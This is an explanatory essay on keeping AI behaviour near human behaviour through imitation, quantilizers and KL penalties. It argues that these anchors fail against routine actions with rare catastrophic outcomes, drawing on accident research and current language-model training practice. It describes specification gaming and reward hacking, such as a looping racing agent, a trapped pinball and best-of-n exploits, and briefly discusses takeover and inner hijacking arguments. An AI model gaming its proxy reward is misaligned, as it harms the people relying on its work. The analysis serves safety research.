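# Ordinary actions with catastrophic outcomes, and the limits of imitation as a safeguard for AI

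## What does it mean to keep an AI close to typical human behavior?

One approach to AI safety is to keep a system's behavior close to what people typically do in the same situation. Researchers have developed theory to support it, and companies have used a version of it to train language models. Typical human conduct has faults, but it also has a track record, which this approach relies on. For some tasks, though, that record is less reassuring than it seems, because competent people occasionally cause a disaster by doing the usual thing.

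Engineers who run large computer networks often take part of the backbone (the long-distance links between data centers) offline to repair a fiber line, add capacity or update a router's software. Suppose an AI takes over this job. Like an engineer, it reads the work order, checks how much spare capacity the other links have, shuts one link down, makes the change and brings the link back. This seems safe mostly because people have done it many times and nearly all of those jobs ended well. If the AI types the commands an engineer would have typed, its jobs should end the same way. Colleagues can also follow what it is doing, since they would have done much the same.

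### Imitation, rewards and hidden loss

Imitation learning means training a system to act as human demonstrators acted. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) treats the demonstrator and the imitator as policies, or rules for picking an action given everything that has happened so far. The aim is for events to unfold much as they would have if the demonstrator had been acting the whole time. Matching most of the demonstrator's actions is not enough, because a single mistake can completely change what happens afterward.

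An imitator learns a set of probabilities over actions. Given a certain work order, perhaps seven engineers in ten would check spare capacity first, two would look for other work scheduled that day, and one would go straight to the shutdown. These probabilities, which usually describe human actions, are called the base distribution, and a system that acts according to them is called the base policy.

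A perfect imitator performs only as well as the people it copies, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out. When imitators do outperform people, they typically do so by carrying out the same actions faster and more consistently. Imitation also requires demonstrations from experts, who are expensive. The paper therefore argues that pure imitation is unlikely to compete with other methods in the long run.

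Reinforcement learning can take a system beyond human performance. The system tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and training makes the high-scoring actions more likely. Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so they use a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that approximates what they want. For the network AI, it might be the number of jobs finished per day. Hidden loss is any harm the proxy reward does not count, such as a backup link that stays switched off afterwards. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes true performance as the sum of the proxy reward and an implicit part that the system never receives as a score. Hidden loss is that implicit part when it is negative.

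Systems that maximize a proxy reward often score well in ways nobody wanted. In the racing game CoastRunners, a trained system drove in a small circle, hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Carey built three simulated tasks in which the proxy differs from the real goal, and in all three the reward maximizer did well on the proxy and badly on the real goal. A pinball player trained on the game's own score trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. A simulated hopping robot, rewarded for leaning forward, leaned until it fell over.

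### Copying, choosing and penalizing

There are three main ways to keep an AI's behavior close to that of humans. The simplest is to train it only to imitate people, without using any reward. This makes the AI predictable but limits how well it can perform.

Another approach is to choose among the better human-like actions. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such an agent, called a quantilizer. It ranks the actions in the base distribution by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks at random from those, in proportion to how often people take each action. With *q* = 0.1, the network AI would draw from the best-scoring tenth of what engineers do. With *q* = 1 it would copy them, and as *q* shrinks toward zero it approaches a maximizer that can choose only from things people sometimes do. No action becomes more than 1/*q*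 times as likely as it was among people, and the method's formal guarantee follows from this limit.

Carey compared quantilizers with reward maximizers and plain imitators on the three tasks. The quantilizers beat the maximizers on all three. The quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitators on the other two. These small experiments support staying close to human behavior over unrestricted optimization more clearly than they support quantilizing over imitation.

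The remaining method lets the system learn from reward but charges it for drifting away from a human-like model. The charge uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives for language models, training maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π₀ is the fixed reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In practice the training program estimates the KL term piece by piece, as log π − log π₀ for each bit of text the model produces. A little arithmetic shows the effect. Raising an action's probability from one in four to one in two costs about 0.7 (times β) whenever the system takes the action. Raising it from one in a million to one in two costs about 13. An action that the system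 takes exactly as often as the reference model costs nothing.

According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a large β holds the model close to the reference, and a small β lets it pursue reward more aggressively. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's probability under the reference by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains why this should help with safety. If a very bad outcome is unlikely under the base policy, the penalty keeps it very unlikely. The paper's results also show that this assurance weakens when the base policy is itself only a learned prediction of trustworthy behavior.

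### How makers train language models in 2025 and 2026

A large language model starts out as an imitator. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it written by people. Its makers fine-tune it on example answers, then apply reinforcement learning.

For some years the usual method for this last step was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and its score serves as the proxy reward. Developers added the KL penalty because reward models make errors, and a system that only maximizes their score may exploit those errors. The reference model for the penalty is often the fine-tuned model from the previous step. In 2024 Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models had a penalty for diverging from a purely predictive base policy.

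That description no longer fits published practice. Much of the newer training rewards results that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, drops the penalty and describes doing so "as a common practice". The reasons it gives are that the model can then change more freely and that training did not become unstable or over-optimize the reward. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) keeps a penalty but varies its strength by subject, and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics. DeepSeek-AI's spending on post-training was more than 10% of what it spent on pretraining, so the stage at which the model can move away from its starting point is no longer a minor step.

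Developers also leave the penalty out where no program can check the answer. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used other language models as judges to supply the reward, a situation close to the one the penalty was meant for. It set the penalty's weight, β, to zero because a penalty did not improve performance. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), training a small model without the penalty barely changed its accuracy. The paper infers that the model had stayed near its base anyway, but similar test scores are only indirect evidence of similar behavior.

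*Scaling Up RL* (2025) instead defends the penalty, arguing that it stabilizes long training runs and limits overfitting to spurious rewards. But as training went on, the KL term came to dominate and learning slowed, so the researchers kept the penalty but periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model in training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses references that are even further from human behavior, because they have already been shaped by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek first trained separate expert models with reinforcement learning, then merged more than ten of them into one by minimizing the KL divergence between the final model and the experts.

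Even a fixed reference may not be especially human. Olmo 3 is fine-tuned on machine-written reasoning examples. The next stage, preference tuning, uses pairs of answers in which the preferred answer comes from a large language model and the rejected one from a much smaller model. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) notes that preference tuning has a built-in pull toward a reference model, which can limit drift. So Olmo 3 has some anchoring even without a penalty in the final stage, but the anchor is a model that learned to reason partly from other models.

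All of these recipes come from open work, and the companies with the strongest closed models may do otherwise. Developers using the open recipes now treat the KL penalty as an engineering setting, which they keep, weaken or drop based on test scores and training stability. Those are reasonable grounds for a training decision, but they provide little evidence about whether the penalty would have prevented a rare disaster.

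### The case for anchoring

Designers cannot list in advance every strategy they would want to forbid, but they don't have to if the AI is anchored to human behavior. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI with the goal of reducing cancer rates. The AI could score well by increasing the rate of some other fatal illness, so that fewer people live to get cancer. Designers would not think to write a rule against this, but hardly anyone would do it, so a quantilizer with a human base distribution is correspondingly unlikely to do it.

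*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) makes the strongest version of this argument. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very people who gained it would accept human extinction. An AI that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a person and easy to tell apart from one, so training that rewards accurate imitation discourages such behavior. Most of the counterarguments the paper examines suppose that a goal-seeking process could arise inside the imitator and hijack it. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a process would have observed its choices affecting only the computation it is part of, so it would have no good reason to model how they affect the outside world.

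The argument is strong for a pure imitator that imitates well, but it does not automatically apply to a system that also learns from reward. It also covers only the risk of extinction, and an AI that poses little such risk can still cause the accidents that people cause.

### Ordinary actions with a catastrophic tail

An ordinary action is a routine act that competent workers perform many times, almost always without harm. Some ordinary actions have a catastrophic tail, a small share of possible outcomes in which the loss is enormous. Suppose a maintenance command causes a billion-dollar outage once in 10,000 uses and is otherwise harmless. Its average cost is then $100,000 per use, far too much for a routine check. Yet an engineer who issues it 500 times over a career has about a 95% chance of never causing an outage. The command is a normal part of engineers' work and will look normal in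 a record of what they do.

On October 4, 2021, during routine maintenance, a command meant to assess spare capacity took down every connection in Facebook's backbone network and cut off its data centers around the world (Facebook, 2021). Facebook's tool for auditing such commands should have blocked this one, but a bug let it through.

If the network AI takes the engineer's place, and the command is one that engineers would usually issue at that point, a good imitator issues it too. A quantilizer may well pick it, since it is common and helps finish the job. The KL penalty on it is close to zero. Each method anchors the system by limiting how far it departs from what people do, which guards against unusual actions but not against a dangerous command that people usually issue.

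In the theory of quantilizers, Carey requires that the hidden loss, averaged over the human demonstrations, stay within some limit. *when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that teachers may forget to mention some failures when they write the reward, but should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. That seems fair for frequent mistakes, but an outage that follows one command in 10,000 is rare enough for a teacher to forget and can still be damaging enough to make the average human loss high. MIRI acknowledged this difficulty when it announced quantilization, listing among the method's weak points the settings in which "ordinary" actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

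## Why do ordinary actions sometimes cause disasters?

An action's effect depends on the state of the system around it, and the person acting usually sees only part of that state. The command that took down Facebook's backbone would have been a harmless mistake if the company's audit tool had worked, but an engineer typing a command cannot see whether such a tool has a bug. Accident researchers have found the same pattern in ferries, aircraft and space shuttles.

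### Hidden states

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) explains why hazardous industries are prone to disasters caused by ordinary actions. Designers install several defenses against each major accident, so when one lapses, work continues with no visible effect. A worker's margin for error then depends on which defenses people in other departments have let lapse. Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium, for example, a shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies were overloading their vehicles, and the ferry company was carrying too many passengers and pressing its crews for time. The company had also moved the ship to a port with a different kind of berth, which changed the docking procedure. Each decision saved somebody money, but none of the people making these decisions could see their combined effect.

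Faults in machines can also go unnoticed. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a paper on backup systems in engineering, describes the rudder control on the Boeing 737, which had a main part and a reserve part. The reserve part was rarely used, so it could fail without anyone noticing. US regulators warned in 1995 that an aircraft might then fly for long periods one failure away from disaster.

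A base rate (how often an outcome follows when people do a task in their usual way) is easy to misread when the risk depends on a hidden state. Suppose a safeguard is out of order one day in 1,000, and a certain command causes an outage one time in ten on those days but is harmless on all others. On average, the command causes an outage once in 10,000 uses, but on any given day the risk is either zero or one in ten, and the engineer running it cannot tell which.

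### Barriers and shared causes

A barrier is any device, rule or check that stops an error from becoming an accident. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compares barriers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but when the holes in many slices line up, an error passes through all of them. Some holes are usually brief and come from slips and rule violations by the people doing the work. Others, such as an alarm that nobody trusts or a procedure that nobody can follow, come from earlier decisions by designers and managers and can remain for years before contributing to an accident.

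Reason also points out that the best people often make the worst mistakes, and that the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. If so, an AI that faithfully copies skilled workers will tend to make similar mistakes in those circumstances.

With independent barriers, it is very unlikely that all the holes will line up. If each of four barriers fails 1 time in 100, all four fail together 1 time in 100 million:

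(1/100)⁴ = 1/100,000,000

This multiplication is valid only if one barrier's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail. Suppose that 1 time in 1,000 a single cause, such as a power cut, disables all four. The chance that they all fail is then about 1 in 1,000, which is 100,000 times higher. A fifth barrier that depends on the same power supply would barely reduce that chance.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is hard to find by testing barriers one at a time. In this example, the shared cause raises each barrier's failure rate from 1% to only about 1.1%.

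The rates in the example are invented, but real systems have failed this way. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into a cloud of volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. A 747 can fly on one engine, and Downer reports that the industry considered losing all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted after the plane glided down out of the cloud. In 1996 a guidance computer on the Ariane 5 rocket received a number too large for it to handle, shut down and passed control to its backup. The backup was identical, so it shut down a few milliseconds later, and the rocket broke apart. A company that used one copy of an AI model to check another would risk the same sort of failure.

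Downer is more broadly concerned with how engineers arrive at very low failure rates. US regulators expect a safety-critical part of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use, which is far too rare to confirm in a laboratory. Engineers instead calculate the rate by multiplying the failure rates of redundant parts. The simple version of this calculation assumes the parts fail independently.

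### Normal accidents and high reliability

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a more pessimistic theory. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999) identifies two properties that together make a major accident almost inevitable. One is interactive complexity, where parts of the system affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot immediately understand. The other is tight coupling, where a change in one part quickly affects many others. In a system with both, small faults combine and spread before anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow calls the result a normal accident because it follows from how the system is built, even if it happens only rarely.

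Collins's *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents* retells one of Perrow's examples, an airliner accident that began with the coffee maker. The crew put out a fire, but it reignited twice. They could not dump fuel, so they had to land overweight, at night, without landing flaps or thrust reversers. The brakes caught fire and failed, and the plane ran off the end of the runway.

Perrow doubts that more safeguards will solve the problem, because each one makes the system more complex. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) retells this case and accepts Perrow's argument about redundancy. It rejects his conclusion that accidents are inevitable, since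 designers can also remove a hazard, simplify a system or loosen its coupling. It adds that an accident can happen even when every part works as designed, if the parts interact unsafely.

Researchers based mainly at Berkeley and the University of Michigan studied organizations that seemed to contradict Perrow. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, where young crews launch and land jets on a short, moving deck. Nearly the whole crew changes every 40 months or so, yet serious failures are rare. The researchers credit constant retraining, long-serving petty officers who carry knowledge from ship to ship, and a willingness to set rank aside. Even the most junior person on deck must halt flight operations if they see a danger, and faces no penalty for being wrong. When the Navy cut one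 ship's preparation period by two weeks to save money, the risks to crew and equipment visibly rose.

Dulac and colleagues reply that these organizations do not test Perrow's theory, because they are not tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far apart, so controllers have time to correct mistakes. In peacetime an aircraft carrier can delay its flights or send them elsewhere. Carrier landings also have a fairly high accident rate compared with many other risky activities. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book from the high-reliability school, concedes in its opening chapter that the units studied in the original research did not necessarily represent the larger organizations around them.

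The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on US nuclear weapons. Craig explains in *Testing Organisation Man* that this case should have favored the high-reliability school, because preventing an accident had the highest priority and the people in charge were highly disciplined. But in *The limits of safety*, Sagan found a long list of close calls in formerly classified archives. Air Force officers had tampered with missiles so they could launch them without orders, and bombers had crashed with nuclear weapons aboard.

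Several close calls came during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A guard in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing a fence, mistaking it for an intruder, and a faulty alarm at a base in Wisconsin signaled that war might have begun. Pilots rushed to their planes, and an official drove onto the runway to stop them. Two other incidents grew out of routine work. The Air Force had flown U-2 aircraft for years to collect samples from Soviet nuclear tests, and nobody thought to cancel the flights during the crisis. One plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. Later, someone at a radar station loaded a test tape simulating a Soviet attack just as a satellite appeared near Cuba, and operators reported a real attack.

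Sagan concludes that the evidence favors Perrow. Craig agrees, and credits the escape from war to individual common sense, cautious Soviet pilots and luck. But the cases do not settle the matter, because no accidental nuclear war took place, and the official who drove onto the runway was making the kind of quick correction that the high-reliability school admires. Sagan's evidence is stronger against the narrower claim that a long record without disaster shows a system to be safe. The nuclear forces had such a record, yet the archives show that they came close to disaster.

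### Drift toward the edge

Rasmussen argues that everyday working practices also move toward the limit of what is safe over time, because workers look for ways to save effort and managers press for lower costs. Safety campaigns counter these pressures, but only while they last. Wider safety margins may not help for long either, since people adapt and use them up. Eventually, Rasmussen writes, "a quite normal variation in somebody's behaviour" can set off an accident. If that person had acted differently, something else would probably have set one off later.

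The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a related process at NASA the normalization of deviance. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarizes it as the gradual redefinition of an anomaly as normal. Engineers had become used to damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, and to foam breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the shuttle before Columbia was lost in 2003. Vaughan writes that in both cases technical experts spent years explaining away the warning signs.

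According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003), foam came off one part of the shuttle's external tank on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. Each safe landing made the problem look less serious than it was. If one such foam loss in ten were fatal, ten in a row would still end harmlessly about a third of the time, and by then many people would have concluded that the foam was only a maintenance issue.

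Most of the evidence for drift comes from looking back after a disaster. Investigators rarely study organizations that drifted just as far without an accident, so the cases cannot show how often drift ends badly. Vaughan wrote much of the Columbia board's chapter on the subject, so it is weak independent confirmation of her theory. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift Rasmussen predicted. The simulation makes his account more coherent, but it does not show how common drift is.

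### Why past losses are a poor guide

Even a complete and accurate record of losses can be misleading if the losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme losses are common enough to dominate the average. Downey, in *The Long Tail of Disaster*, ranked 125 of the costliest disasters in history and found that doubling the rank roughly halved the cost. The eighth-costliest, for example, cost about a seventh as much as the costliest, Chernobyl.

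Downey then fitted a lognormal distribution, a common model in which the logarithms of the costs follow a bell curve. It predicts that about 1 disaster in 1,000 on such a list will cost more than $500 billion. Downey puts the actual rate at 16 in 1,000, but only one of the 125 disasters listed, Chernobyl, cost more than that, which makes the rate 8 in 1,000. Both rates are well above the prediction, but they depend on a single event.

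A power law is a simple way to see why this matters. Suppose that when a certain kind of accident happens, the chance that it costs more than *x* million dollars is 1/*x*, starting from a minimum of $1 million. To keep the average finite, assume that no loss can exceed $1 trillion. The average loss is then about $14.8 million, made up as follows:

| Size of loss | Share of accidents | Contribution to the average |
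|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $10 million | 90% | $2.3 million |
| $10 million to $100 million | 9% | $2.3 million |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 0.9% | $2.3 million |
| Over $1 billion | 0.1% | $7.9 million |

More than half of the average loss per accident comes from one accident in 1,000. A company that has had 100 accidents has about a 90% chance of never having had a billion-dollar loss. Without one, its average would be about $7 million, less than half the true figure. A single billion-dollar loss would then more than double the company's average.

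Real losses need not follow this formula. Most of the disasters on Downey's list are storms and earthquakes, and a different heavy-tailed distribution fits them best. But any average loss is hard to estimate when the tail is this heavy, including the average human loss on which Carey's condition for quantilizers depends. People may have done a job thousands of times without producing enough evidence to estimate that average.

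### Consequences for imitation

An imitator copies what people do, but much of what makes human work safe is the system around the people doing it. Rochlin and colleagues found that crews on aircraft carriers learn how to run the whole operation safely by working on the ship, and that little of this knowledge is written down. Reason adds that people prevent accidents through timely adjustments, which rarely attract attention because nothing goes wrong. A log of network maintenance would contain the commands that engineers typed, but it might not contain the remark from a colleague that made one of them wait an hour. If the company moves that colleague elsewhere once the AI takes over, the same commands become more dangerous.

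In principle, an imitator can learn the adjustments too. A good enough copy of a deckhand would stop flight operations whenever the deckhand would. To learn this, it would need access to what the deckhand sees and hears, and enough examples of people stopping, which are much rarer than examples of people carrying on.

Drift creates a different problem, because typical human behavior includes shortcuts. If most engineers skip a check, an AI that imitates them will usually skip it too. Removing the jobs that ended badly from the training data would not help much, since nearly all the jobs with a skipped check ended well. Developers can't simply train the AI on the written rules either. Rasmussen notes that people practically never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can go on strike just by following them that strictly.

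A fixed imitator would at least not drift further, since it has no incentive to save effort. It would keep working practices as they were when the record was made, however close to disaster they were. But if its developers also reward it for finishing more jobs per day, they bring back the pressure that moved people toward disaster in the first place.

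## How much safety does imitation guarantee on paper?

Taylor designed the quantilizer to limit the harm an AI can do while pursuing a proxy reward. Her 2016 paper gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A quantilizer built on the habits of human traders could also contribute to a crash, but its expected damage would be at most a fixed multiple of theirs. In MIRI's summary of the result, that multiple is at most 10 when *q* is 0.1 and at most 100 when *q* is 0.01.

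### The 1/q bound

A person takes action a with probability p(a), and the quantilizer takes it with probability Q(a). The quantilizer works down its ranking, setting Q(a) to p(a)/*q* for each action until the human probabilities add up to *q*. The action at the cutoff gets the remaining probability, which is never more than p(a)/*q*, and every action below the cutoff gets zero.

Here is an example with invented numbers for the network AI, where the proxy reward is jobs finished per day and *q* = 0.2.

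| Way of working | Engineers choose it | Jobs per day | Quantilizer chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All checks, one link at a time | 60% | 3 | 0% |
| All checks, two links at a time | 25% | 5 | 25% |
| Shortened checks | 10% | 7 | 50% |
| No checks | 5% | 9 | 25% |

The top 20% of what engineers do consists of all the work without checks (5%), all the work with shortened checks (10%) and a fifth of the work on two links at a time (5%). Dividing each percentage by 0.2 gives the last column.

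Now let L(a) be the average hidden loss from action a, and assume for the moment that it is never negative. The bound takes three steps:

1. For every action, Q(a) ≤ p(a)/*q*.
2. Multiplying both sides by L(a) gives Q(a)L(a) ≤ p(a)L(a)/*q*.
3. Adding up over all actions gives Σ Q(a)L(a) ≤ (1/*q*) · Σ p(a)L(a).

The left side of the last line is the quantilizer's expected hidden loss, and the right side is the human's expected hidden loss divided by *q*. The method's main attraction is that its designers do not need to know what the hidden loss is or which actions cause it.

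How close the quantilizer comes to the limit depends on which method causes the damage. If working without checks does $1,000 of hidden damage on average and the other methods do none, the engineers cause $50 of damage on average and the quantilizer causes $250, five times as much, which is the most that *q* = 0.2 allows. If the damage comes from working on two links at a time instead, both averages are $250. If it comes from the slowest method, the engineers' average is $600 and the quantilizer's is zero.

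The worst case arises when the proxy reward favors the hazardous shortcut. A reward for speed often does this, since skipping a check saves time. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes a similar point about flawed scores in general. A score that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because the ranking stays correct. But if the score overrates one bad behavior that is already fairly common, even a small move away from the starting point can make it dominant.

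### Why no other rule guarantees more

For any other rule for choosing actions, let *t* be the largest factor by which the rule makes an action more likely than it is for people. Nobody knows where the hidden loss lies, so a guarantee has to cover the possibility that all of it comes from the action with this largest factor. In that case, the rule's expected hidden loss is *t* times the human average.

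To match the quantilizer's guarantee, a rule therefore cannot raise any action's probability by more than a factor of 1/*q*. Within that limit, a rule earns the most proxy reward by raising the probability of the best-scoring action as far as allowed, then that of the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. A quantilizer does this, so another rule can earn more proxy reward only by accepting a weaker guarantee.

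The older satisficer, an agent that accepts any action scoring above some threshold, has no such guarantee. MIRI points out that one effective way to satisfice is to build a maximizer. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if people hardly ever would.

Carey shows that a rule that sometimes does something people never do has no limit on its losses. The same problem affects a system that always takes the action with the highest weighted sum of reward and human-likeness. If people take that action once in a million choices, the system takes it a million times as often. If actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, the probability that a person takes any exact action is zero, so no guarantee remains. In 2019 Carey wrote that all the published methods for combining imitation with reinforcement learning were variations on this weighted sum.

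The quantilizer's guarantee holds only if it uses the true human probabilities, and a developer normally has only a learned copy of them. Cohen and colleagues explain that a cautious learner gives some probability to actions that no demonstrator would take. If the copy gives such an action a probability of 1 in 1,000, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 can take it 1 time in 10. The guarantee also requires that an action does the same harm whether an AI or a person takes it, which may be false if the AI works without the colleagues who used to catch mistakes.

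### Choosing q

A smaller *q* earns more proxy reward and permits more hidden loss. Carey combines the two in a lower limit on true performance:

average proxy reward − *k*/*q*

Here *k* is the most that people lose on average through hidden losses, in the same units as the proxy reward. In the network example, engineers finish 4.2 jobs a day on average, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.2 finishes 7, and one with *q* = 0.05 always works without checks and finishes 9. Their guaranteed performance depends heavily on *k*:

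| Human hidden loss *k* | Imitation (*q* = 1) | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.15 | 6.75 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 3.95 | 5.75 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | −0.5 | −21 |

The best *q* is different in each row. A developer who knew *k* could pick the right one. But most engineers' records would contain no losses from the maintenance command, even though it costs $100,000 per use on average. Someone relying on those records would conclude that the first row applies and choose the smallest *q*, which is the worst choice if the third row applies.

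The guarantee can also be correct but useless. If engineers issue that command in every job, their average hidden loss is $100,000 per job. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 is then guaranteed only to keep the average hidden loss at or below $1 million per job, and few companies would let it run their network on those terms.

### Hidden benefits

The second step of the derivation fails if L(a) can be negative, meaning that an action does some good that the proxy reward does not count. Such benefits are common in ordinary work. For example, an engineer who makes every check sometimes notices a fault that would have caused trouble a month later, and nobody records the catch.

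If the slowest of the four ways of working has a hidden benefit of 10 and the one without checks has a hidden loss of 120, the two cancel out among engineers, since 60% of 10 equals 5% of 120. The engineers' average hidden loss is therefore zero. The quantilizer's is 30, not the zero that the simple bound would imply, because it never uses the slowest method and works without checks a quarter of the time. It keeps the dangerous part of human work without the part that made up for it, which is why Taylor warns against using quantilizers where ordinary actions have extreme stakes.

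Carey extended the theory by asking which strategy gives the best guarantee under different limits on the hidden part of performance. If hidden benefits can't exceed *c* but hidden losses can be any size, a quantilizer still gives the best guarantee, but that guarantee is weaker by (1 − *q*)*c*/*q*. With *c* = 10 and *q* = 0.2, the difference is 40, which is enough to account for the loss of 30 in the example.

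If instead hidden losses have a limit and hidden benefits do not, quantilizing never guarantees more than the better of maximizing and imitating. A maximizer is guaranteed at least the highest proxy reward minus the largest possible loss, and an imitator is guaranteed at least the human average minus *k*. When little can go wrong, as in drafting a maintenance plan that an engineer will check, the designers may as well let the system maximize.

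If neither losses nor benefits have a limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee. Any departure from the human probabilities, however small, means doing something more often than people do and something else less often. The action done more often could have hidden losses of any size, and the one done less often could have hidden benefits of any size.

Real losses and benefits are finite, so strictly speaking this last case never arises. But for a backbone network, the limits on them are so wide that formulas based on those limits guarantee almost nothing. Taylor's original assumption, that actions can be much worse than they look but not much better, suits narrower tasks in which the proxy reward measures nearly all of the work's benefit.

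### Tests of quantilizers and a close relative

Carey's three experiments do not follow the theory closely. Quantilizers beat reward maximizers in all three but beat imitators only on the hopping task, where they did best despite having no guarantee. The guarantee applied only to pinball, where the hidden part of the reward was a penalty for trapping the ball and so could never be positive. In pinball, a smaller *q* did not even consistently raise the proxy score.

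Two features of the human data probably help explain this. In the hopping task, people who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so the attempts with the most lean were generally good ones. The maximizer went wrong by leaning further than any successful hopper would. There was also more data for hopping, with 3,835 recorded attempts compared with only 380 games of pinball. The top 1% of 380 games is about four games, which is very little to learn from. Carey notes that a real quantilizer sees only a sample of human behavior and only approximates the distribution that the theorems describe.

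The experiments used small networks and tested whether quantilizing prevents everyday reward gaming. None of the three tasks involved a rare disaster, so the results have no bearing on an action that goes wrong once in a million times. The experiments date from 2019, and quantilizing has not become a standard engineering method since. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page last edited in December 2024, describes the quantilizer as "more of a theoretical tool" than a design someone could build.

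Best-of-n sampling is closely related to quantilization. A language model writes *n* answers to the same prompt, and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. An answer can be returned only if it is among the *n* draws, so its chance of being returned is at most *n* times its probability in a single draw. The same limit holds for a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n*, so the same bound on hidden loss applies.

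It has the same weakness. Wahi notes that the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's initial probability and the number of draws. If 1 answer in 1,000 contains a flaw that the reward model scores above everything else, a system that draws 10 answers and returns the highest-scoring one will return a flawed answer about 1% of the time. With 1,000 draws, it will do so about 63% of the time.

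*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which Dubois and colleagues observed the decline. They added 25% noise to the preference labels, about the level of disagreement among real annotators, and performance got worse once *n* went above 16. That corresponds to a *q* of about 0.06, so even fairly mild selection was too much for a reward model of ordinary quality.

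*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) explains when this happens. With many draws, the chosen answer comes from the extreme upper end of the scores, so the result depends on whether correct or incorrect answers reach higher there. If both sets of scores follow bell curves and the scores of incorrect answers vary widely enough, drawing more answers can make the results worse. The paper's experiments support this explanation. The condition resembles the one for quantilizers, since in both cases the damage depends on what ranks highest.

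Researchers have also looked for ways to stop selecting in time. The same paper derives a warning sign from the reward scores alone, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents an algorithm that relies on reward hacking beginning at a threshold. These tools suit mistakes common enough to show up in the scores or in a test of normal size. A disaster that follows one action in a million would probably not show up in either.

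### Repeated decisions

Taylor also warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and most jobs are a series of decisions. The bound also applies to the total harm if each decision causes harm separately, but it fails when the harm comes from a combination of decisions.

Suppose engineers skip the waiting period after a change 1 time in 10, at random. Skipping it once is harmless, but skipping it on two successive changes causes an outage, so the engineers cause an outage in 1 pair of changes out of 100. Skipping the wait saves time, so a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 that treats each change as a separate decision always skips it. It causes an outage in every pair, 100 times as often as the engineers, although *q* = 0.1 is supposed to limit the increase to a factor of 10. Over *n* decisions, the factor can be as large as (1/*q*)ⁿ.

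The remedy is to treat the whole series as a single action and choose from the top tenth of complete series. That restores the factor of 10 but gives up most of the benefit. For example, if a person makes 100 independent decisions, and each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the total averages about 50. A quantilizer that chooses from the top tenth at each decision scores about 95. One that chooses from the top tenth of complete series scores only about 55, because good and bad decisions average out over a long series, so even the best series are not far above the mean.

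*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses quantilizers among methods that limit how hard an agent optimizes. It warns that a naive version might also produce agents that cannot plan over the long term, which would make them unsuitable for many of the jobs people want done.

### The arithmetic of scale

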